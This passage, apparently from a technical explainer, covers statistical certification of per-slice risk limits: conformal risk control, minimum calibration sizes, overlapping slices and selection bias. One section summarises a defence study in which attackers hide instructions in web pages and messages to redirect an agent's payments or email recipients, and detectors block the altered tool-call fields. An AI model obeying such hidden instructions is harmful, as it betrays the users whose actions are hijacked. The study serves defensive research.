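The researchers then used a single threshold cautious enough to keep every slice's upper bound within the limit. The miss rate in the beam fell to between 2% and 18%, and only head and neck tumours remained above 10%. But the intervals became much wider everywhere, and outside the beam they almost never missed the dose.

Like the highest uncorrected bound, a single threshold of this kind needs no Bonferroni correction. The claim fails only if the bound fails for the slice that requires the most cautious setting, and the probability of that is at most δ. In this study, though, the calibration data came from one patient per tumour site, while the Hoeffding margin alone requires at least 116 independent cases at these settings. The results are therefore evidence that the approach helps, but they don't certify the intervals.

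### The smallest slice that can be calibrated

Because conformal risk control adds an imaginary loss of B, a slice with no calibration losses at all still needs B/(n + 1) ≤ α. If n + 1 is below B/α, no setting qualifies, and the rule returns the most cautious one. In practice, that means a set with every possible answer in it, or a system that refuses every request. High-probability guarantees have higher minimums. For pass-or-fail outcomes, where B = 1, the smallest usable slices are:

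| Risk limit α | Calibration-average guarantee | 95% confidence, one slice | 95% confidence, 20 slices at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 57 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 117 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 597 |

The minimum number of calibration examples rises with the largest possible loss. Bates and colleagues illustrate their method with brain scans, where missing a stroke has a loss of 100. If the limit on average loss is 1, a slice that can contain strokes needs at least 99 examples, while a slice whose largest possible loss is 10 needs at least nine. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (Aldirawi and Guo, 2026) allows a separate maximum loss, B, for each slice. B has to be the largest loss that can occur, which may be greater than the largest loss in the calibration data.

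In the same November 2026 paper, Aldirawi and Guo prove that other rules face the same barrier. Suppose n + 1 is below B/α, and a rule chooses a setting t that is less than fully cautious when none of the n calibration examples causes a loss. Now take n examples that never cause a loss and one that causes a loss of B at t, and shuffle them. With probability 1/(n + 1), the harmful example is the new input. The calibration examples are then all harmless, so the rule chooses t and incurs the loss B. Its expected loss is therefore at least B/(n + 1), which is above α, so the rule breaks its guarantee.

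This argument applies to every deterministic rule that uses only the slice's own data and whose guarantee holds for all exchangeable data with losses of this type. It requires the most cautious setting only when the calibration data contain no losses. Aldirawi and Guo prove that if a rule also ignores the order of the examples and chooses λ from a continuous interval with finite endpoints, it must choose the most cautious setting whatever the calibration data. That stronger result does not extend to finite lists of settings. Neither result rules out methods that use data from other slices or make further assumptions about the distribution.

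Randomised rules are also an exception, but not a useful one. With nine examples and a 5% limit, a developer could calibrate to 10%, then toss a coin and deploy that setting on heads or the fully cautious one on tails. The risk averages at most 5%, as promised, but if the coin lands heads, users may face a risk of 10% or more.

Slices just above the minimum size also leave part of their risk limit unused, because the number of failures has to be whole. With 30 examples and a 5% limit, conformal risk control allows no failures, and the average risk is 1/31, or 3.2%, if the scores have no ties. That is 1.8 percentage points below the limit. With 39 examples, it allows one failure and the average risk is exactly 5%.

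### Pooling rare slices: tool calls

In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) ran into the barrier with language-model agents that use software tools. A tool call has several fields, such as the recipient and body of an email. The agents read web pages and messages in which an attacker may have hidden instructions, for instance to redirect a payment. Text from these sources can legitimately influence the body of an email but should never determine its recipient.

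The researchers therefore divided fields into slices by role, including *target* (where an action goes), *credential* (whose authority it uses), *command* and *content*. A detector scores how much each field resembles the untrusted text rather than the user's request, and the system allows the field if its score is below the threshold for its role. A failure is an allowed field that the attacker has changed. Each threshold comes from the conformal risk control formula, so it has a calibration-average guarantee.

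Controlling risk over whole calls failed badly for individual roles. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, a method with a 10% limit on the average failure rate across all fields had an overall failure rate of 2.9% but let through every attacked target field.

The data came from recorded runs of six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had 145 to 531 target fields for calibration, enough for a 1% limit. Credentials were much rarer, with 0 to 22 fields per calibration set. With n calibration fields, the lowest limit the formula could support was 1/(n + 1), which for credentials averaged between 6.7% and 63.6% depending on the model. The researchers therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands. The pool could support limits of 0.14% to 0.49%, so a 1% limit was feasible for every model.

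No credential failures occurred in the tests, but the certificate covers only the pool. By the inequality R_j ≤ R/w_j, if credentials make up 3% of the pool, the credential risk could be as high as 33% when the pooled risk is 1%. Rahman and colleagues therefore describe credentials as "empirically controlled rather than individually certified". The six models together provided only about 91 credential fields. With no failures, that many fields would support an upper limit of about 3% on the credential risk at 95% confidence. A 1% limit would require 299 fields with no failures.

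The researchers also offer a more demanding high-probability version, which uses Clopper-Pearson bounds and divides δ equally among the final slices. A model with 145 target fields meets the formula's minimum for a 1% limit but falls well short of 299. The exact bound also assumes that fields are independent, so an agent that fills in several target fields in one task should contribute only one field from that task.

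Both versions count failures among all fields of a role, including those that nobody attacked. In the benchmarks, attackers tried to influence about 85% to 94% of target fields. A certificate from data with few attacks would be much weaker evidence about what happens during an attack.

Role-specific thresholds cut the attack success rate from 39.7% to zero, but agents also completed fewer tasks. When the system rejected every call with a suspicious field, task completion fell from 35.1% to 9.9%. Restoring suspicious fields to trusted values where possible raised it to 25.2%. A simpler defence, which also checked fields one by one but had no adjustable risk limit, completed 32.3% of tasks under the same policy and let 2.1% of attacks succeed. All these figures come from replaying recorded runs, so they do not show how an agent would react to a blocked call.

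### Falling back to a larger slice

Pooling merges rare slices before calibration. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) instead arranges slices in a tree, with all questions at the root, subjects below it and difficulty levels within each subject. Each slice has its own confidence threshold. The model answers a question if its confidence meets the threshold of the smallest certified slice that contains the question. Otherwise it tries the next larger slice, and it abstains if its confidence falls short at the root too.

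Despite its name, the method gives a high-probability guarantee. It uses a Clopper-Pearson bound to limit the error rate among answered questions, and it divides δ by the number of slices in the tree. The researchers calibrate each larger slice only on the questions left unanswered in its smaller slices, because these tend to be harder than average.

The main test used ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions, with α = 10% and δ = 5%. The researchers divided the questions in half at random 500 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. The table compares a single threshold with the tree:

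| Model | Questions answered | Error rate among answers | Trials above the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% → 47.8% | 7.0% → 1.8% | 11.0% → 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% → 47.5% | 6.7% → 2.0% | 9.0% → 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% → 8.4% | 5.4% → 2.5% | 9.4% → 3.0% |

For Qwen3-4B, Bonferroni's rule accounted for 10.6 of the 37 percentage points of lost answers. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with many subjects, the models abstained on almost every question at the same limit.

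A certificate in this tree covers only the questions answered at its own slice. Suppose there are too few hard chemistry questions to certify, so they move up to chemistry as a whole. If they make up 5% of the answers given there, all of them could be wrong while chemistry stays within its 10% error limit. Even a certified slice is only partly protected, since questions that fail its threshold may still be answered under a more lenient one higher up. But each answered question falls under exactly one certificate, so if all the certificates hold, the error rate over all answers is at most 10%.

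The ARC results also provide little evidence about protecting particular subjects or groups of users. The dataset has no subject labels, so the tree contained only difficulty levels, which the researchers defined by the model's confidence. The "hard" slice was the third of questions on which the model was least confident.

One gap in the formal guarantee is that the experiments used the same data to calibrate every level of the tree, which adds an error term to δ. The researchers estimate that this term is usually below 1%, though it reached 34% in the worst case on ARC. Calibrating each level on separate data removes the term but reduced the share of questions answered by about 1 to 6 percentage points.

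The other gap is the choice of threshold, and separate data does not close it. For each slice, the method tries 100 thresholds and keeps the most lenient one that passes. That would be safe if risk and its upper bound rose steadily as the threshold became more lenient, but the error rate among answered questions need not behave this way. Any of the lenient thresholds may pass by luck, as happened with the alarm filter when its developers left out the correction. This may be one reason why the single threshold exceeded the limit in 9% to 11% of trials instead of 5%. (Another is the test design, since an unusually easy calibration half leaves an unusually hard test half.)

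Learn-then-Test closes this gap. With Bonferroni's rule over 100 thresholds and the five slices of the ARC tree, a slice would need at least 88 answers without an error, compared with 44 if the threshold were fixed in advance. Testing from the strictest threshold to the most lenient and stopping at the first failure keeps the minimum at 44, as long as the strictest threshold lets at least 44 questions through.

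## Slices that overlap

Many natural slices overlap. A patient can be over 60 and have diabetes, and a chatbot request can be both medical and in Spanish. The certificates for the separate slices remain valid, and Bonferroni's rule and Holm's method still combine them into a simultaneous guarantee. Benjamini-Hochberg needs more care when slices share test data. But a limit of α on every slice no longer limits the overall risk to α, even if the slices together contain every input.

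### How the overall risk exceeds the limit

Suppose a system receives 1,100 inputs. Of these, 900 belong to both slice A and slice B, and the system handles them all correctly. Another 100 belong only to A and 100 only to B, and the system fails on all 200. Each slice then has 1,000 inputs and 100 failures, a risk of 10%. The overall risk is 200/1,100, or about 18%.

The same arrangement works for any number of slices. Let m slices share a safe core, and let each also have a dangerous part of its own, with a share d of all inputs, where the system always fails. The core has a share of 1 − md, so each slice's risk is d / (1 − md + d). Setting this equal to α gives d = α / (1 + (m − 1)α), and the overall risk, md, is

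mα / (1 + (m − 1)α).

With a limit of 10%, that is 18% for two slices and 53% for ten.

No other arrangement gives a higher overall risk R. If a slice's risk is at most α, its failures are at most α/(1 − α) times its successes. Those successes make up at most a fraction 1 − R of all inputs. Every failure lies in at least one slice, so adding up the m slices gives R ≤ mα(1 − R)/(1 − α), which rearranges to the formula above.

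A developer who knows how large the slices are can use a more precise bound. Let p_j be the share of inputs in slice j and α_j its risk limit. Slice j contributes failures on at most p_jα_j of all inputs, so

R ≤ Σ p_jα_j.

For two slices with 10/11 of the inputs each, this gives 18% again. The p_j can add up to more than 1 because an input is counted once for every slice it belongs to. If every input belongs to exactly k slices, the bound counts each failure k times, so dividing it by k gives α when all the limits are equal. For example, k = 2 when the slices are by sex and by age band.

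The simplest fix is to certify the whole population as one more slice. With a 10% limit and an error budget of 5%, going from ten slices to eleven raises the number of clean tests Bonferroni requires per slice from 51 to 52. The tests for the extra slice must be a random sample of all traffic, not separate samples from each slice pooled together. The same random sample can also be used to certify the other slices, since each test counts for every slice that contains it.

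### Splitting the slices into atoms

Another option is to remove the overlap by dividing all inputs into *atoms*. An atom is a set of inputs that belong to exactly the same slices, such as patients who are over 60 and have diabetes but not heart disease. Atoms don't overlap, and every slice is made up of whole atoms, so a limit on the risk in every atom also applies to every slice and to the whole population.

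The difficulty is that m slices can produce up to 2^m atoms, so ten slices can produce 1,024. At a 10% limit, each atom needs at least nine calibration examples for even a calibration-average guarantee, or 9,216 in total if the atoms are equally common. Atoms are rarely equally common, and some can be extremely rare: if each slice contains 20% of inputs, independently of the others, only about one input in ten million falls in all ten.

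Aldirawi and Guo simulated the effect with three yes-or-no labels, giving eight possible combinations. With 100 calibration examples and a 10% limit on the failure rate, calibrating each combination separately produced sets containing 6.3 of the eight combinations on average. The failure rate in a rare slice was only 0.5% because combinations with too little data got sets containing all eight. Calibrating the overlapping slices instead and taking the union of their sets reduced the average size to 4.6, with a failure rate of 6.2% in the rare slice.

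Atoms are more practical when there are few slices. *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) reports a simulation with four overlapping groups, which form at most 16 atoms. Two methods that fitted a separate term for every atom achieved accurate coverage in each group.

### Using the most cautious threshold

The developer can calibrate a conformal threshold for each slice on all of that slice's examples, including those it shares with other slices. For a new input, the system uses the highest, and so most cautious, threshold among the slices that contain it. Each slice's own threshold would already keep the slice's average risk at or below α, and raising the threshold for some inputs cannot increase that risk.

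*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) assumes exchangeable data and gives a calibration-average guarantee for every slice above a chosen minimum share of the population. The list of slices always includes the whole population, so the overall guarantee follows. If the list is infinite, the highest threshold may be too hard to compute.

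The list of slices cannot be arbitrarily rich. Barber and colleagues measure richness by the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points from which the slices can pick out every possible subset. They prove that when the VC dimension is about 2n or more, where n is the number of examples, no method does essentially better than a pooled limit strict enough to protect the smallest slice. Slices made by a single straight cut through the data reach this VC dimension when there are more than twice as many features as examples.

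With a short list, the main drawback is unnecessary caution. Suppose half of an easy slice, A, also lies in a much harder slice, B, and B's high threshold eliminates failures in the shared half. If the system fails on 10% of the other half, A's failure rate is only 5%. More calibration data does not help, because the thresholds are correct for each slice. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about taking the union of the slices' prediction sets, which is equivalent here.

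### Fitting all the thresholds together

Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2022), in *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, avoid this waste by fitting the thresholds jointly. Their simpler algorithm, BatchGCP, gives each slice an adjustment λ_j, positive or negative. The threshold for an input is a starting value plus the adjustments of all the slices that contain it. The algorithm chooses the adjustments that minimise the average *pinball loss*. For a score s and a threshold t, this loss is

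(1 − α)(s − t) if s is above t, and α(t − s) otherwise.

A score above the threshold counts as a failure. To see why minimising this loss controls every slice, take a slice with 100 calibration examples and α = 10%, and raise its adjustment by a tiny amount ε. If there are 15 failures, their loss falls by 15 × 0.9ε, or 13.5ε, while the loss on the other 85 examples rises by 8.5ε. Raising the adjustment therefore reduces the total. The two effects balance only at ten failures. At the minimum, no adjustment can improve the total, so every slice has a failure rate of 10% on the calibration data, however much the slices overlap. (This assumes that no scores lie exactly on a threshold.)

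A correct failure rate does not guarantee useful sets. A system could return every possible answer for 90% of inputs and no answer for the other 10%, and it would meet a 10% limit in every slice. The second algorithm, BatchMVP, rules this out by also requiring the right failure rate among inputs that receive the same threshold. It works as follows:

1. Round all thresholds to a fixed grid of values.
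2. For every combination of a slice and a threshold value, compare the failure rate with α. Square the difference and multiply it by the combination's share of inputs.
3. Take the combination with the largest result and shift the threshold for its inputs so that their failure rate is as close to α as the grid allows.
4. Repeat until the total error in every slice is below a chosen tolerance.

Each shift, or *patch*, can disturb other slices that contain the same inputs. The process still ends, because every patch lowers the average pinball loss by at least a fixed amount. This proof works only if no narrow range of scores contains too many of the inputs.

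If the tolerance is met, the failure rate for a combination differs from α by at most √(tolerance / share), where share is the fraction of inputs in that combination. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the error is at most 3.2 percentage points for a combination with 10% of inputs, but it can reach 10 points for one with 1%.

Jung and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated data with 20 overlapping groups, 15,000 calibration examples and a 90% coverage target. BatchGCP was almost exactly on target in every group, and BatchMVP was within about one percentage point. The most cautious threshold gave too much coverage in nearly all groups. The results were similar when they predicted incomes from Californian census data, with groups defined by race and sex.

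BatchMVP's formal guarantee on new data is much weaker than these results. It holds with high probability over independent calibration draws, but its error terms are large. For the first experiment, which took about 46 patches on average, the bound on the remaining error is above 1 at any tolerance, though the error itself can never exceed 1.

None of this protects the intersections of slices. Suppose women over 60, women under 60, men over 60 and men under 60 each make up a quarter of users. If the risk is 20% for women over 60 and men under 60, and zero for everyone else, then men, women, users over 60 and users under 60 all have a risk of 10%. A developer concerned about women over 60 has to list them as a separate slice.

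### Adding the new input to the fit

Fitting many adjustments to limited data produces thresholds that suit the calibration examples better than they suit new inputs, so the failure rate on new inputs is too high. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) observed this in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* with ordinary pinball regression when there were 5 to 10 adjustable terms for every 100 calibration examples.

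Their solution is to include the new input in the regression. Since its right answer is unknown, the method tries every possible answer y:

1. Compute the score of y for the new input and add it to the n calibration scores.
2. Fit the threshold function to all n + 1 scores by minimising the pinball loss.
3. Include y in the prediction set if its score is at or below the fitted threshold for the new input.

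When y is the right answer, the new input is exchangeable with the calibration examples and the regression treats them all alike. The balance between failures and successes holds over the n + 1 examples in each slice, and the new input is equally likely to be any of them. Its chance of failure is therefore at most α in every slice, on average over calibration sets. This guarantee requires independent data but holds for any distribution and any model.

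If the scores have a continuous distribution, Gibbs and colleagues also prove that the coverage in slice j is at most

1 − α + m / ((n + 1)p_j).

With ten slices, 1,000 calibration examples and a 90% target, a slice with 20% of the inputs has coverage between 90% and 95%. A randomised version achieves exactly 90%. The method requires a new regression for each input, though the paper provides an algorithm that is faster than refitting for every possible answer.

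The method can use other functions of the input besides slice membership. The developer chooses the functions, and the threshold is a weighted sum of them. Coverage is then still at least 1 − α under any covariate shift that makes each input more or less common in proportion to f(x), where f is a non-negative weighted sum of the chosen functions.

For example, the list might contain a constant and an indicator for night driving, which is 1 at night and 0 otherwise. The function 1 + 2 × night describes a shift in which night driving becomes three times as common relative to day driving. The guarantee covers this shift and every other change in the balance of day and night, so the developer does not have to predict which one will happen. It does not cover a change from dry to wet nights unless the list also has a function for rain.

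The list must be much shorter than the calibration set. With n + 1 or more independent functions, the regression can fit every score exactly, and the method returns every possible answer. For richer families, Gibbs and colleagues add a penalty on complicated threshold functions. Coverage may then fall short of 1 − α for some shifts, but the method can estimate the shortfall.

Rare slices can also make the sets large. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) compares methods for predicting the course of Alzheimer's disease. The method of Gibbs and colleagues restored coverage in the subgroups. However, in rare clinical subgroups with occasional very large errors, its prediction bands were 1.68 times as wide as those from one pooled threshold. The study's own method reached the same coverage with bands up to about 35% narrower in the clinical subgroups. The two methods did not differ in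 large demographic groups.

*Automatically Adaptive Conformal Risk Control* (Blot, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to failures that come in degrees, under the same conditions on the loss as conformal risk control. For images, it also replaces hand-written slices with features from a neural network trained to predict the right threshold for each image. This adapts the threshold to difficult images, but the guarantee then applies to weighted sums of the network's features, which are harder to explain to a regulator than "patients over 60".

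### Slices that depend on the right answer

Some important slices depend on the outcome as well as the input. A moderator may want to limit failures on comments that mention religion and are toxic, but the system has to set a threshold without labels showing which comments are toxic.

*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) handles this by giving each possible answer its own threshold. Its main algorithm runs one pinball regression on the calibration data, with slices defined by both the input and the correct answer. For a new comment, it checks the answer "toxic" against the threshold for toxic comments of that kind, and "not toxic" against the threshold for non-toxic ones. Membership in a slice can also be fractional. For instance, if the system can't observe a user's age group, it can use the probability of each group, although the proof assumes these probabilities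 are correct.

For independent data and continuous scores (the algorithm can add random noise to break ties), the guarantee is that with probability at least 1 − δ, the coverage in every slice j is within

(1/p_j) × [C√(m/n) + m/n + max(α, 1 − α) × √(2 ln(4/δ)/n)]

of 1 − α. C is a constant whose value the proof does not specify. A similar bound covers shifts in both inputs and outcomes, if the chosen functions can describe them. The error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as much data. Under the earlier bound for BatchGCP it would take 16 times as much.

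The formula is more useful for comparing algorithms than for certifying a system. With 10,000 calibration examples, ten slices, α = 10% and δ = 5%, the terms without C alone allow an error of 14 percentage points in a slice that contains 20% of the inputs. Bairaktari and colleagues also extend the method of Gibbs and colleagues to slices of this kind. The extended method gives a smaller error on average over calibration sets, but it again requires a regression for every new input.

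The main algorithm was tested on online comments with 16 overlapping groups, defined by eight demographic attributes and two labels. It had the smallest average coverage error when each group had more than 500 calibration examples. With 250 per group, a simpler method with one threshold per label did better.

A method that hits the target exactly in every slice also has no margin to offset the overlap effect. In Aldirawi and Guo's simulation with three labels and 6,400 examples, the Kandinsky regression had an overall failure rate of 13% to 14% at a 10% target. Taking the union of separately calibrated sets gave 9.6% when the labels were independent and 10.2%, slightly over the target, when they were correlated. Adding the whole population as a slice would address this for both methods.

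A developer who needs a certificate can use any of these methods to set the thresholds, then test the finished system on new data, computing a Clopper-Pearson bound for each slice. The regression target has to be stricter than the certified limit, because a system whose true risk equals the limit will rarely pass.

### Calibrating each slice or the deployed set

Aldirawi and Guo compare two methods for cases where failures vary in severity and slices depend on the right answer. Under the usual conditions for conformal risk control, both methods give every slice a guarantee that holds on average over draws of the calibration data.

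The *union method* builds a separate set for each slice, containing only answers that belong to that slice. It calibrates each set with the conformal risk control formula and shows the user their union. Since the union contains every slice's set, its loss is no higher than that of any single slice's set.

The *direct method* uses one cutoff for the whole set. For each slice, it finds the cutoff at which the loss of the complete set meets that slice's limit. It then deploys the most cautious of these. Before calibration, it can also learn an adjustment to the scores from separate data.

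The union method can be too strict because it doesn't account for how one slice's answers help another. Aldirawi and Guo's example has three equally likely disease grades, 0, 1 and 2. The loss is the squared distance from the true grade to the nearest grade in the set, with a maximum of 4, and the average loss must not exceed 0.1. One slice contains patients with grades 0 and 2, and the other contains those with grades 1 and 2.

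Suppose a patient's true grade is 0 and the first slice's own set contains only grade 2, so the loss is 4. The combined set usually contains grade 1 as well, which reduces the loss to 1. The union method still counts the loss as 4, so it can omit grade 0 only 5% of the time, while the direct method counts the actual loss and can omit it 12.5% of the time. Switching to the direct method shrinks the average set from 2.750 grades to 2.675 and raises the first slice's risk from 0.04 to the permitted 0.1.

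This gap can persist with unlimited data. It disappears for losses that depend only on whether the set contains the right answer, and for slices defined by the input alone, provided that all slices end up with the same cutoff.

In other experiments, the average number of answers in the deployed set was:

| Experiment | Union method | Direct method | Direct method with learned adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
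| Three yes-or-no labels, slices defined by the labels | 1.58 | 1.31 | 1.16 |
| Three yes-or-no labels, slices defined by the input | 1.32 | 1.33 | 1.69 |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | 2.32 | 2.52 | 3.57 to 4.99 |

The direct method did best in the first experiment, where the slices depended on the labels and needed similar cutoffs. In the second experiment, there was no gap to recover, and learning an adjustment only made the sets larger. About one in eight inputs in the second experiment belonged to no slice, and every method gave these inputs an empty set. As a result, the overall risk exceeded the limit even though the guarantee held in every slice.

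The eye-disease experiment used 2,428 images with five grades of severity and overlapping slices such as "grades 2 to 4" and "grades 3 and 4". The loss was the distance to the nearest grade in the set, and the risk limit was 0.1. One pooled threshold gave a risk of 0.208 in the most severe slice. The union method reduced this to 0.036 and kept the other slices below 0.06. Calibrating each grade separately failed for grade 3, which had about 24 calibration images, but the formula required at least 39.

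The direct method produced larger sets because it gave every patient the cutoff for the severe slice, which had to be much more cautious than the others. For healthy eyes the risk fell to 0.002, far below the limit. When Aldirawi and Guo used three quarters of the data to learn the adjustment and only a quarter to calibrate, the severe slice was too small to calibrate in 98% of trials, and the direct method returned nearly all five grades for every patient. The union method, which widens the sets only for the slice that lacks data, returned 3.77 grades on average with the same split. Aldirawi and Guo could not verify that the images were separate from the classifier's training data or came from different patients, so these figures can be used to compare the methods on one collection of images but not to certify the classifier for a clinic.

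## Slices chosen after seeing the data

The methods so far assume that the tester fixed the list of slices before looking at any results. But developers often look for the regions where the system did well and then ask for a certificate for those regions, based on the same tests.

Suppose a system has a true risk of 10% in each of 100 equally common slices, and a tester runs 30 tests per slice. A slice passes all 30 with probability 0.9^30, or 4.2%, so about four slices will show no failures. The developer merges these four into one region and calls it reliable. The region's 120 tests without a failure seem to show a risk of at most 2.5%, but the true risk is still 10%.

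If the developer had named these four slices in advance, 120 clean tests would have been strong evidence, since at a risk of 10% their probability is about 3 in a million. But if the developer searches 100 slices that each have a 10% risk, at least one passes all its tests 98.7% of the time. Even a single clean slice seems to certify a risk of at most 9.5%, so nearly every search ends in a false certificate.

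Fithian, Sun and Taylor write in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (2017) that "the answer must be valid, given that the question was asked." In their example, scientists measure many quantities but test only those whose estimates are more than one standard error from zero. A test with a 5% error rate then wrongly rejects 16% of the true null hypotheses they test.

### Dropping slices and moving boundaries

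Milder forms of selection cause the same bias. Suppose the developer drops only the slices with more than two failures. About 41 slices remain, with an observed failure rate of 4.8% and an apparent upper bound of about 6%, although the true risk is still 10%.

Moving a boundary works the same way. Suppose a car fails 10% of the time at every speed, and a tester sorts 3,000 tests by speed. The longest run of consecutive passes will contain about 59 tests on average. If the developer draws the boundaries of a "safe speed range" around that run, the passes seem to certify a failure rate of at most 5% in that range.

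The bias is worst when the slices are alike, because then luck alone decides which one has the best result. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated ordinary 90% confidence intervals for whichever candidate had the best result. When the candidates did not differ, the intervals contained the true value less than 1% of the time. Intervals for regions that a regression tree picked out of pure noise contained it 36% of the time. When the real differences were large, both rates were close to 90%, because the same candidate or region would have been selected on almost any data.

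Published audits contain this error too. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, studied audits of differential privacy, a formal limit on how much a model can reveal about whether a particular record was in its training data. Auditors attack the model and calculate a lower bound on the leakage. In five of the six earlier works the researchers re-examined, the auditors had chosen the attack's threshold using the same scores they used to calculate the bound, without correcting for this. Valid methods gave bounds 5% to 93% lower.

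In simulations with a known answer, the uncorrected method was wrong up to 19.4% of the time, against a nominal 5%. The error rate increased with more data. In the setting where it was highest, it rose from 1.8% with 100 samples per group to 19.4% with 10,000.

### Searching on one half and certifying on the other

*Sample splitting* is the simplest remedy. The tester divides the data at random, looks for slices in one part and calculates the certificate from the other. The search can take any form, including plots, hunches and automated tools such as Slice Finder, because it doesn't use the second part.

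In the opening example, the tester could use 15 tests per slice for the search and 15 for the certificate. About 21 slices would pass all 15 search tests. These slices would have about 315 certificate tests in total, and about 10% would fail, giving a correct upper bound of about 13%.

The two parts must be independent, so all the tests from one patient or conversation have to go into the same part. The tester must also split the data only once, because trying another random split after disliking the result is selecting again.

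Splitting the data leaves less for both finding safe slices and bounding their risk. Suppose 20 of the 100 slices have a risk of 1% and the other 80 have a risk of 10%. With 15 tests per slice, the search selects about 17 of the safe slices but also about 16 of the risky ones. The merged region has a true risk of 5.4%, and the second half of the data gives an upper bound of about 7%.

If the tester used all 30 tests for the search, the region would contain about 15 safe slices and three risky ones, with a true risk of 2.7%. Running 30 new tests in each of these 18 slices would give an upper bound of about 4%. This adds only 540 tests to the original 3,000, so running new tests in the chosen slices is often more efficient than splitting the old ones.

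Another option is to reuse the data in rotation. Dorseuil and colleagues divide it into five parts, select on one part and use the other four to calculate the bound. They do this once for each part, with a fifth of the error budget each time, and report the best of the five bounds. In an audit that had already used a valid split, this raised the lower bound on leakage by up to 40%.

### Bounds for everything that might be chosen

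The tester can instead declare a family of slices in advance and calculate bounds that hold for all of them at once. The developer may then choose any slice in the family after seeing the results, and its bound will still be valid.

With Bonferroni's rule and 100 slices, each slice has an error budget of 0.05%, and 30 clean tests give an upper bound of 22.4% on a slice's risk. If all the bounds hold, the four clean slices together also have a risk of at most 22.4%, which is a valid bound, though much higher than 2.5%.

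Declaring a larger family can improve this result. Suppose the family contains every possible combination of the 100 slices. The tester divides the error budget equally among the 100 possible sizes of combination, and then equally among all combinations of the same size. There are 3,921,225 ways to choose four slices, so each set of four gets an error budget of about 1 in 8 billion. Even so, 120 clean tests give an upper bound of 17.3%, because merging four slices quadruples the number of tests, while the number of clean tests required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

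This approach stops working when the family is infinite, such as every age range or every rectangle on a map. Cherian and Candès handle such families with the *bootstrap*, which estimates sampling error by drawing new datasets from the existing one:

1. Draw n results at random from the n test results, with replacement.
2. For every group in the family, calculate how far its failure rate in the new dataset is from its rate in the original.
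3. Scale these differences for group size, since small groups vary most, and record the largest.
4. Repeat many times and take the 95th percentile of the recorded values. This determines the margin for every group.

Overlapping groups tend to vary together, so the margin can be smaller than Bonferroni's. The family can be infinite as long as its VC dimension is finite, which is true of intervals, rectangles and straight cuts. One simulation used 4,000 data points and 1,275 intervals of an input that ranged from 0 to 5. The model's prediction sets had a 90% coverage target. With 95% confidence, coverage was at least 80.2% in every interval of length 1 and at least 83.0% in every interval of length 2.

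The guarantee is *asymptotic*, meaning that the error probability approaches δ as the amount of data grows but may exceed δ on smaller datasets. In the researchers' simulations, bounds with a nominal confidence of 90% all held at once in only 81% to 87% of trials with 100 to 400 data points, and in 88% to 91% of trials with 1,600. The bootstrap also fails completely if the system passes every test, because every new dataset also contains only passes and the margin is zero. For a short list of slices with few failures, Clopper-Pearson bounds with Bonferroni's rule are safer.

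Cherian and Candès flag problem groups by calculating a bootstrap p-value for each group and then applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. They prove that this controls the false discovery rate in large samples if the groups do not overlap or if outcomes are pass-or-fail. Both results assume that the auditor knows the target rate in advance. For an infinite family of groups, they instead suggest splitting the data and using one part to find a finite list of groups, for example with a regression tree.

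They applied both methods to COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. Among defendants with high-risk scores, they certified with 90% confidence that the share who reoffended was at least 1.87 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones. They used the flagging procedure to find groups whose false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders with high-risk scores, was more than five percentage points above average. It flagged younger Black defendants and nearly every group under 25. An audit by race alone would have missed the broader pattern among young defendants.

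### Ignoring slices that never had a chance

Simultaneous bounds correct for every slice in the family, including those that obviously fail. In *Locally Simultaneous Inference*, Zrnic and Fithian (2024) reduce this correction by splitting the error budget in two. The tester uses a small part, such as 0.5%, to rule out slices that could not plausibly have been chosen, then uses the remainder for an ordinary simultaneous correction over the slices that are left.

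The proof relies on a fixed set of slices that could plausibly be chosen given the true risks, which are unknown. With probability at least 99.5%, this set contains the chosen slices and lies inside the set that the tester corrects for, so the tester corrects for enough slices even though the results determined the list.

In the opening example, the method doesn't help, because every slice had the same chance of being clean. If the tester could rule out 90 of the 100 slices, the upper bound for a slice with 30 clean tests would fall from 22.4% to 16.5%. But 30 tests are rarely enough for that. If the tester divides the 0.5% equally among the slices, they can rule out a slice only if it fails at least 21 of its 30 tests. The method is more useful when each slice has hundreds of tests. It also requires a definite selection rule, such as "every slice with no failures".

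### Correcting for the selection event

*Conditional selective inference* asks how surprising a result is among slices that passed the selection rule. Suppose the developer selects every slice with at most two failures in 30 tests. For a selected slice with k failures, the upper bound is the risk p at which

P(K ≤ k; p) / P(K ≤ 2; p) = δ.

At δ = 5%, this gives:

| Failures in 30 tests | Ordinary upper bound | Upper bound given selection |
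|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 15.1% |
| 1 | 14.9% | 57% |
| 2 | 19.5% | 100% |

A slice that only just met the rule gets no useful bound, because every selected slice must have done at least that well. If the rule is "no failures", as in the opening example, every selected slice only just meets it, so every bound is 100%. Each bound also applies to one selected slice individually. A developer who publishes only the bounds for the clean slices has made a further selection.

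Neufeld and colleagues nevertheless argue that conditional guarantees are the right goal. In one of their simulations, where one candidate was truly better than the rest, 90% intervals with Bonferroni's correction contained the winner's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate won. Zrnic and Fithian point to a drawback of the conditional approach, citing a proof that for every conditional method, some simultaneous method has at least as much power.

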